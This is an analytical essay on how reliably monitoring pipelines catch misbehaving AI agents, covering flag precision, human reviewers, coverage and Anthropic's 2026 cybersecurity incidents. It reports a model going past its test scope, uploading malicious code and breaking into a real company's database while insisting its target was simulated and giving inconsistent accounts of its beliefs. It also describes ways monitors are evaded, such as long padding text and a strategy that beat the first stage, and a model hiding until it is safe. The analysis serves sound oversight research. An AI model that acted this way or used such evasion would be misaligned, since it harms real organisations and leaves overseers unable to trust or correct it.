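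Auto mode alone caught 800 of the commands, people alone caught six, both caught 137 and neither caught 110. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to notice. People refused only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, a correlation of about 0.09 between the two sets of decisions. Blocking every command that either caught would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%.

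Giving the two stages different information should make their errors less alike. Auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. Anthropic found that adding those explanations and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked some that users had clearly requested.

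Anthropic also tested auto mode and an offline monitor that reads the chain of thought on three of the cybersecurity incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66% of the agent's actions in one incident and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third. The offline monitor would probably have missed the first incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the targets were simulated, but it caught the other two. Each would have handled one incident badly, but together they covered all three. Three incidents are a very small sample, but they show why adding a monitor with different inputs can help more than adding one that reads the same text.

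When one company's models monitor each other, a monitor might also deliberately overlook another copy's misconduct. Anthropic tested for this in artificial scenarios and saw no sign of it, but the samples were small and the company thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

### Anthropic's second stage

In April 2026, Anthropic described a system for monitoring internal use whose first stage flags between 0.3% and 1.2% of the traffic the monitors read. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, then summarizes the remaining flags in several layers to bring the most worrying actions to researchers' attention. This second stage removes 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-completion monitor and leaves about 30 summaries a week for a researcher.

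To test this stage, Anthropic added five harmful transcripts from an internal exercise to a day of ordinary traffic. The pipeline surfaced four of them. Applying both figures to the million-transcript example gives:

| | False flags | Real cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| After the second stage | 500 | 7.2 | 1.4% |

The second stage has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 5%, or 16, so precision rises about sixteenfold. Reviewers would still read about 70 harmless transcripts for each one that shows harmful intent. At 50 a week, they would need about ten weeks to read the remaining 507.

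Five transcripts is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true share recovered runs from about 28% to 99.5%, so between 2.6 and 9 of the nine real cases might survive, and precision could be between 0.5% and 1.8%. If Anthropic had planted 50 transcripts and recovered 40, the interval would have been about 66% to 90%. It is also unclear which stage missed the fifth transcript, because an earlier version of the first-stage monitor caught only four of the five, a later version caught all five, and Anthropic does not say which was running during the test.

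Anthropic changes the filters regularly without remeasuring how many real cases they let through. It also did not run a similar test on the completion-only monitor's second stage. Repeating the measurement matters because a change that improves a filter overall can still make it miss cases it used to catch. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against simulated attacks, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

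A later stage cannot catch a case that the first one missed. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors found one strategy that got past both versions of the first-stage monitor almost every time, so even a perfect second stage would catch almost none of the attacks that used it.

Long transcripts can also weaken the first stage. On one difficult benchmark, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of harmful transcripts when it reasoned before answering. When the company added 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the harmful part and another 200,000 after it, the monitor caught 32%. Without reasoning, its detection rate fell from 90% to 5%. In practice, the monitor runs many times over a long session, so harmless text after the harmful part should matter less than it did in this test.

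### Filtering on what the harm requires

The first stage can look for something that must be present for the harm to happen, instead of looking for harm or alarming language. In a cybersecurity test, almost every transcript describes an attack because that is the assignment, so words such as "exploit" and "credentials" barely distinguish an attack on a real company from one on a fictional target. But a model can't break into an outside company's systems from a test environment unless it can reach the internet, and internet access leaves traces such as public addresses in the transcript.

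Anthropic's first search in July 2026 used this idea on a limited set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search the day it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and had found three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, and four of those six attacked the same organization. The earliest incidents dated from April.

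The fourth incident, from January, was in runs that Anthropic's AI agents had missed when choosing what to scan, so a more careful reading of the original 141,006 would not have revealed it. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

In its second search, reported in September, the company applied the same test to 481 million transcripts. The scan passed on 9.2 million of them for further review, and Claude found nothing among those as serious as the four known incidents, which comprise seven runs.

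These seven runs make up one in 69 million of all the transcripts, but one in 1.3 million of those the scan passed on. The scan removed 98% of the transcripts and made the known cases about 52 times as common among those that remained. Its errors should also differ from those of the language model that reads the remaining transcripts, because an agent may persuade a monitor that its target is fictional without removing a public address from the record.

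If the true rate of real cases were seven in 9.2 million, a reviewer that caught them all would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 1.3 million for half of its flags to be right. Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 40%. The known incidents are also similar to one another, because the same outside partner built all the tests involved.

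This method works best when a harm requires something uncommon that software records. An agent needs access to a monitor's settings to disable it, and has to issue a delete command to remove a colleague's jobs. Developers can search for these actions regardless of what the agent writes about them. Deceiving a user requires only a conversation, so filtering for conversations would remove almost no transcripts.

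### Human reviewers make mistakes too

Pipelines like these usually end with a human reviewer, whose judgment also has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers were told to expect sabotage half the time. In 17 of 49 reviews of harmless research records, they judged sabotage more likely than not.

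Reviewers with that false-positive rate, about 35%, would confirm 173 of the 500 false flags left after the second stage in the million-transcript example. If they also recognized 90% of the real cases, precision would rise only from 1.4% to 3.6%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they would confirm 25 false flags and about 6.5 real cases, for a precision of about 21%. A confirmed flag may then justify a closer investigation, but about four in five would still be harmless.

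Reviewers' expectations can affect both false alarms and missed cases. A reviewer who believes that half the transcripts are real cases will tend to read an ordinary bug as sabotage. If reviewers know that about one in 70 is real, they should require stronger evidence, but they may also start dismissing everything.

Anthropic has seen reviewers wrongly dismiss flags even when real problems were common. In April 2026, it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks its models practice on, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as faulty tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags from its automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. That spring, problems had also begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. It is now tightening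 the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Attention can also fade over a long queue. In the study with 1,053 testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The testers were busy with a programming task and hadn't been told to look for danger, so trained reviewers should do better. Still, the result gives developers a reason to remove false alarms before people see them, since a shorter queue might improve reviewers' sensitivity as well as save time.

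Developers can measure reviewers' errors by planting transcripts known to be harmful or harmless among the real ones, without telling reviewers which are planted. Some planted cases should be subtle, and some should appear late in a shift. A second reviewer should not know the first one's verdict and should, where possible, check different evidence. For example, if an agent reports that it backed up a database before deleting it, one reviewer could read the transcript while the other checks whether the backup exists.

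## Judging what a flag, or a lack of flags, shows

In the million-transcript example, about four in five flags were still false after two automated stages and a good human reviewer. Investigators can reach a firmer conclusion about a single transcript by adding other kinds of evidence. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a real case by a likelihood ratio, just as the flag did.

### Following up one flag

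Suppose an agent's job is to free disk space on a server. It writes in its chain of thought that the audit log "only causes trouble," and the monitor flags the transcript. The prevalence and the monitor's error rates are the same as in the first example, and the other percentages in this table are invented. Each applies to transcripts that already show all the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Real cases that show it | Harmless transcripts that show it | Odds of a real case afterwards | Probability |
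|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 90% | 1% | 1 to 1,111 | 0.09% |
| The agent switched off the log without permission | 50% | 0.5% | 1 to 11 | 8.3% |
| Its final report leaves this out | 80% | 20% | 1 to 2.8 | 26% |
| In reruns, it does the same after reading that the log must stay on | 60% | 6% | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| When asked, it denies having anything to hide | 90% | 99% | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |

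The action changes the odds most, because few harmless agents switch off a log that nobody told them to touch. A probability of 8% easily justifies a day of reruns, but it doesn't justify announcing that a model sabotaged a server. If the agent had left the log alone, the odds would have fallen by about half, to 1 to 2,200, and the investigation could have stopped.

The denial barely changes the odds, since guilty and innocent agents would both probably deny it. A confession would be stronger evidence. If 10% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones led to a confession, the odds after a confession would rise to 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. Follow-up questions are therefore worth asking, but a reassuring answer is not enough to close a case.

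A developer can measure the percentages for harmless transcripts by reviewing past false alarms. If five in 1,000 false alarms contain an unauthorized change to a log, the figure is 0.5%. The percentages for real cases are much less certain because they have to come from test transcripts with known harmful behavior. A second reading of the same text by a similar monitor would add little evidence.

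### What a model says it believes

Anthropic revised its account of its cybersecurity incidents after doing this kind of follow-up work. In July 2026, the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had regularly written that the real internet was a simulation. It withdrew this account that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

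The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's system. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then entered a real security company's database using credentials that one of these machines had leaked. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

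Anthropic first checked whether the model could tell a real system from a simulation. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the session without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

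Anthropic then edited the tool result that preceded the upload to look more real, and reran the session from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Since the model's behavior didn't change with its stated belief, the belief can't have been the main reason for what it did.

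The model answered follow-up questions inconsistently. When Anthropic paused the session shortly after the model committed to the upload and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, so a reviewer who asked only then would have almost always received a denial. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when told that no operator would read the reply. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

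None of this shows that Mythos 5 wanted to harm anyone. In reruns where one added line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning. Given the reruns, that seems a better description than honest error or scheming.

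A single session can also make a model look more restrained than it usually is. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but in most reruns from the same session it continued. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The original transcripts alone would not have revealed either result.

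Reruns also have weaknesses. A rerun that starts late in a session includes everything the model has already done, and Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it was doing. It stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Full reconstructions avoid this problem, but models may recognize them as simulations. Newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's reconstruction only after writing, correctly, that it was a simulation. Language models also graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

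The claim that the target was simulated, which misled Anthropic's staff in July, would also have misled its offline monitor. In a cybersecurity test, that claim is very weak evidence. An agent in a properly sealed exercise will usually write that its target is simulated, and so did the agent that attacked a real company, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A monitor could reduce the risk of being misled by scoring the actions once without the agent's explanations and again with them. If a transcript looks dangerous without the explanations but harmless with them, somebody should check whether they are true.

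### When every copy has the same weights

The strongest objection to applying base rates to AI is that transcripts from one model all come from the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. In disease screening, one patient's cancer is almost no evidence about whether the next patient has it. But if a single session shows that a model will sabotage its overseers, every other copy may be ready to do the same, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the session as one case in a million.

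Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. An investigator who had confirmed just one of those nine runs would have been right to expect more such runs.

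But the other 34 runs used the same weights. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 10% to 36%, and it applies to one kind of test with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Copies with the same weights respond alike to the same situation, but most sessions are not in that situation. If one session in 100,000 resembled the institute's test and the model misbehaved in a fifth of those, the prevalence would be two in a million. After confirming a case, investigators should therefore rerun the model to measure how often it does this in the same circumstances, and also ask how often those circumstances arise.

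Evidence about one model also applies to related models, but only partly. When Anthropic reconstructed the kind of exercise involved in the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Shared weights also let a developer learn from flags that are individually weak evidence. Suppose a developer monitors a million transcripts and expects 500 false alarms. A new model has a disposition that leads to harm in 80 of the transcripts, and the monitor catches 72 of those. Only about one in eight of the 572 total flags is correct, so no single flag is strong evidence.

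The total is more informative. If false alarms are independent, their number varies from one batch to the next with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, here about 22.4. The excess is

72 / 22.4 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce an excess this large in only about one batch in a thousand. A developer who dismissed all 572 flags because each was probably false would miss strong evidence about the model.

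Everything depends on knowing that 500 was the right number to expect. If the new model's style sets off slightly more false alarms and the true figure is 550, the excess is only 22, or 0.9 standard deviations. Let B be the expected number of false alarms, E the excess, and u the uncertainty in B as a fraction of B. Then the size of the excess in standard deviations is

E / √(B + (uB)²)

With B = 500, E = 72 and u = 10%, the result is 1.3, which is unremarkable. More data would hardly help, because the error in the expected number grows as fast as the excess. With ten million transcripts, B rises to 5,000 and E to 720, but the result only reaches 1.4.

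To keep the excess at three standard deviations in the original million, the developer would have to know the expected number to within about 1.7%. That would take around 3,300 earlier false alarms, or 6.6 million harmless transcripts. The transcripts would have to come from a model that lacks the disposition but otherwise writes the same way. An older version may not qualify, since the rate of alarming remarks can change several-fold between releases. If false alarms clustered in groups of ten, the standard deviation would rise to about 71, and an excess of 72 would be ordinary.

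An innocent habit could also produce the excess flags. If a model starts calling any failed test "sabotage", every copy will do so, and its flag count will jump. The count can show that the model has changed without showing that it has become dangerous.

Sorting the flags by what the agent did usually works better than counting them. Suppose all 72 true flags involve an agent editing log settings, and the developer would normally expect five false alarms of that kind. There would then be about 77 such flags instead of five. Even if the developer should have expected 25, the excess would be clear, and reviewers would know which transcripts to rerun first.

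### How much of the traffic the monitor reads

A lack of flags is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that a dangerous model would have produced some. A monitor's sensitivity describes the transcripts it reads, so it has to be multiplied by coverage, the share of real cases that occur in traffic the monitor reads:

share of real cases found = coverage × sensitivity

If a pipeline scans a quarter of the traffic and flags 80% of the harmful transcripts it scans, it catches 20% of all harmful transcripts. If it finds none in a million transcripts of total traffic, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on prevalence of 15 in a million. With full coverage and perfect sensitivity, the bound would be three in a million.

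Anthropic's prompt-and-completion monitor also read about a quarter of agent exchanges in April 2026, although the completion-only monitor covered more.

The share of traffic read equals coverage only if harm is equally likely everywhere. If nine in ten attacks would take place in the 1% of sessions that go unread, reading the other 99% would catch at most one attack in ten. This can happen even when the model isn't trying to avoid monitoring. Gaps in monitoring tend to occur where a team has set up something unusual, such as a test environment built by an outside partner, and unusual setups are also where models face situations their training did not prepare them for. A scheming model that could tell which sessions were monitored would make the problem worse.

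### Would a model that attacks once attack again?

Low coverage matters less if a dangerous model would make many attempts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on this to argue that its monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from certain kinds of misalignment. According to the report, a model with harmful aims would probably act on them repeatedly, and many of the attempts would take place where monitors are reading. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and the company could then respond before the damage became catastrophic.

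Let c be coverage, s sensitivity and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the monitors miss them all with probability (1 − cs)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − cs)^k

| Attempts | Caught at least once, if the chance per attempt is 20% | Caught at least once, if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 87% |

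If a harmful model would attack often enough, even a poor monitor would almost certainly catch it, and a lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a developer initially sees a 10% chance that a model is disposed to make 20 attempts in a month. If the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, a month without a confirmed case lowers the developer's estimate to about 0.13%.

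This calculation relies heavily on the attempts being independent, and shared weights are a reason to doubt that they are. Copies of one model that think alike may also hide in the same way. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors found a strategy that got past the first stage almost every time, so the monitors would have been hardly more likely to catch it in 20 attempts than in one. If there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model has found such a strategy, the chance of catching the model can't exceed 70%, however many attempts it makes. In the example, the month without flags would lower the suspicion from 10% to only 3.3%.

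The assumption of repeated attempts can also fail. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a misaligned model might decide it must avoid being caught, and so do nothing noticeable for many months after release. A lack of incidents would then not be enough to show that the model was aligned. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that a less skilled predecessor would have failed at the same strategy and revealed it. It relied less on past experience when judging Claude Mythos Preview, which was a larger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been.

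Anthropic restricts the argument to reversible threats from its own internal use and addresses irreversible harms in a separate claim. The restriction is sensible, because catching a second attempt doesn't help if the first one copied the model's weights to an outside server.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions the argument's assumption that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the milder misbehavior that developers already see and tolerate. If an agent switches off a log to hide something, a reviewer who has read dozens of transcripts about over-eager agents may take it for another one, and nobody would respond even though the monitor caught the attempt. thezvi also points out that Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

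In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's case in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating because the cybersecurity incidents had left it more uncertain, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

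METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

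If the methods would probably give a reassuring result either way, a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR's agreement with the rating therefore does little to support the argument from silence. METR agrees because of what the models cannot do, and that reason will weaken as they become more capable.

The terms of METR's review affect how much readers can rely on it. METR's staff worked only from the internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since given evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. A company with a veto has little reason to allow an unfairly harsh review, so METR's criticisms are probably more informative than its agreement.

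### A search that found nothing

Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats is a useful test of how to interpret a lack of flags, although it concerned users' intent, not the model's behavior. The filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months, so they checked none of the chats from that period. According to The Next Web, Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from those months and flag harmful biological content.

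| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming (attempts to defeat the safeguards) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

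The result makes it unlikely that many contractors outside the red-teaming work openly asked for help with biological weapons. How many could have done so undetected depends on the scan's sensitivity. If Sonnet 5 would catch half of such conversations, it would be unlikely to find none if there were more than about four. If it would catch only a tenth, because the users disguised their purpose or spread a project over several short chats, there could have been 28.

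The review is weaker on red-teaming. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible with about 35 of the 378 being concerning. Red-teamers ask for dangerous material as part of their job, so their transcripts would look alike whether or not they meant harm, and reading more transcripts might not show whether any of them did. Red-teaming is also the role a malicious person would have wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

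The same contractor platforms also had a flaw that a few contractors exploited to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. The company wrote that discovering the missing filters had led it to believe in an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." If other gaps are more likely, a developer should lower its estimate of coverage everywhere else and find a lack of flags from its other monitors slightly less reassuring.
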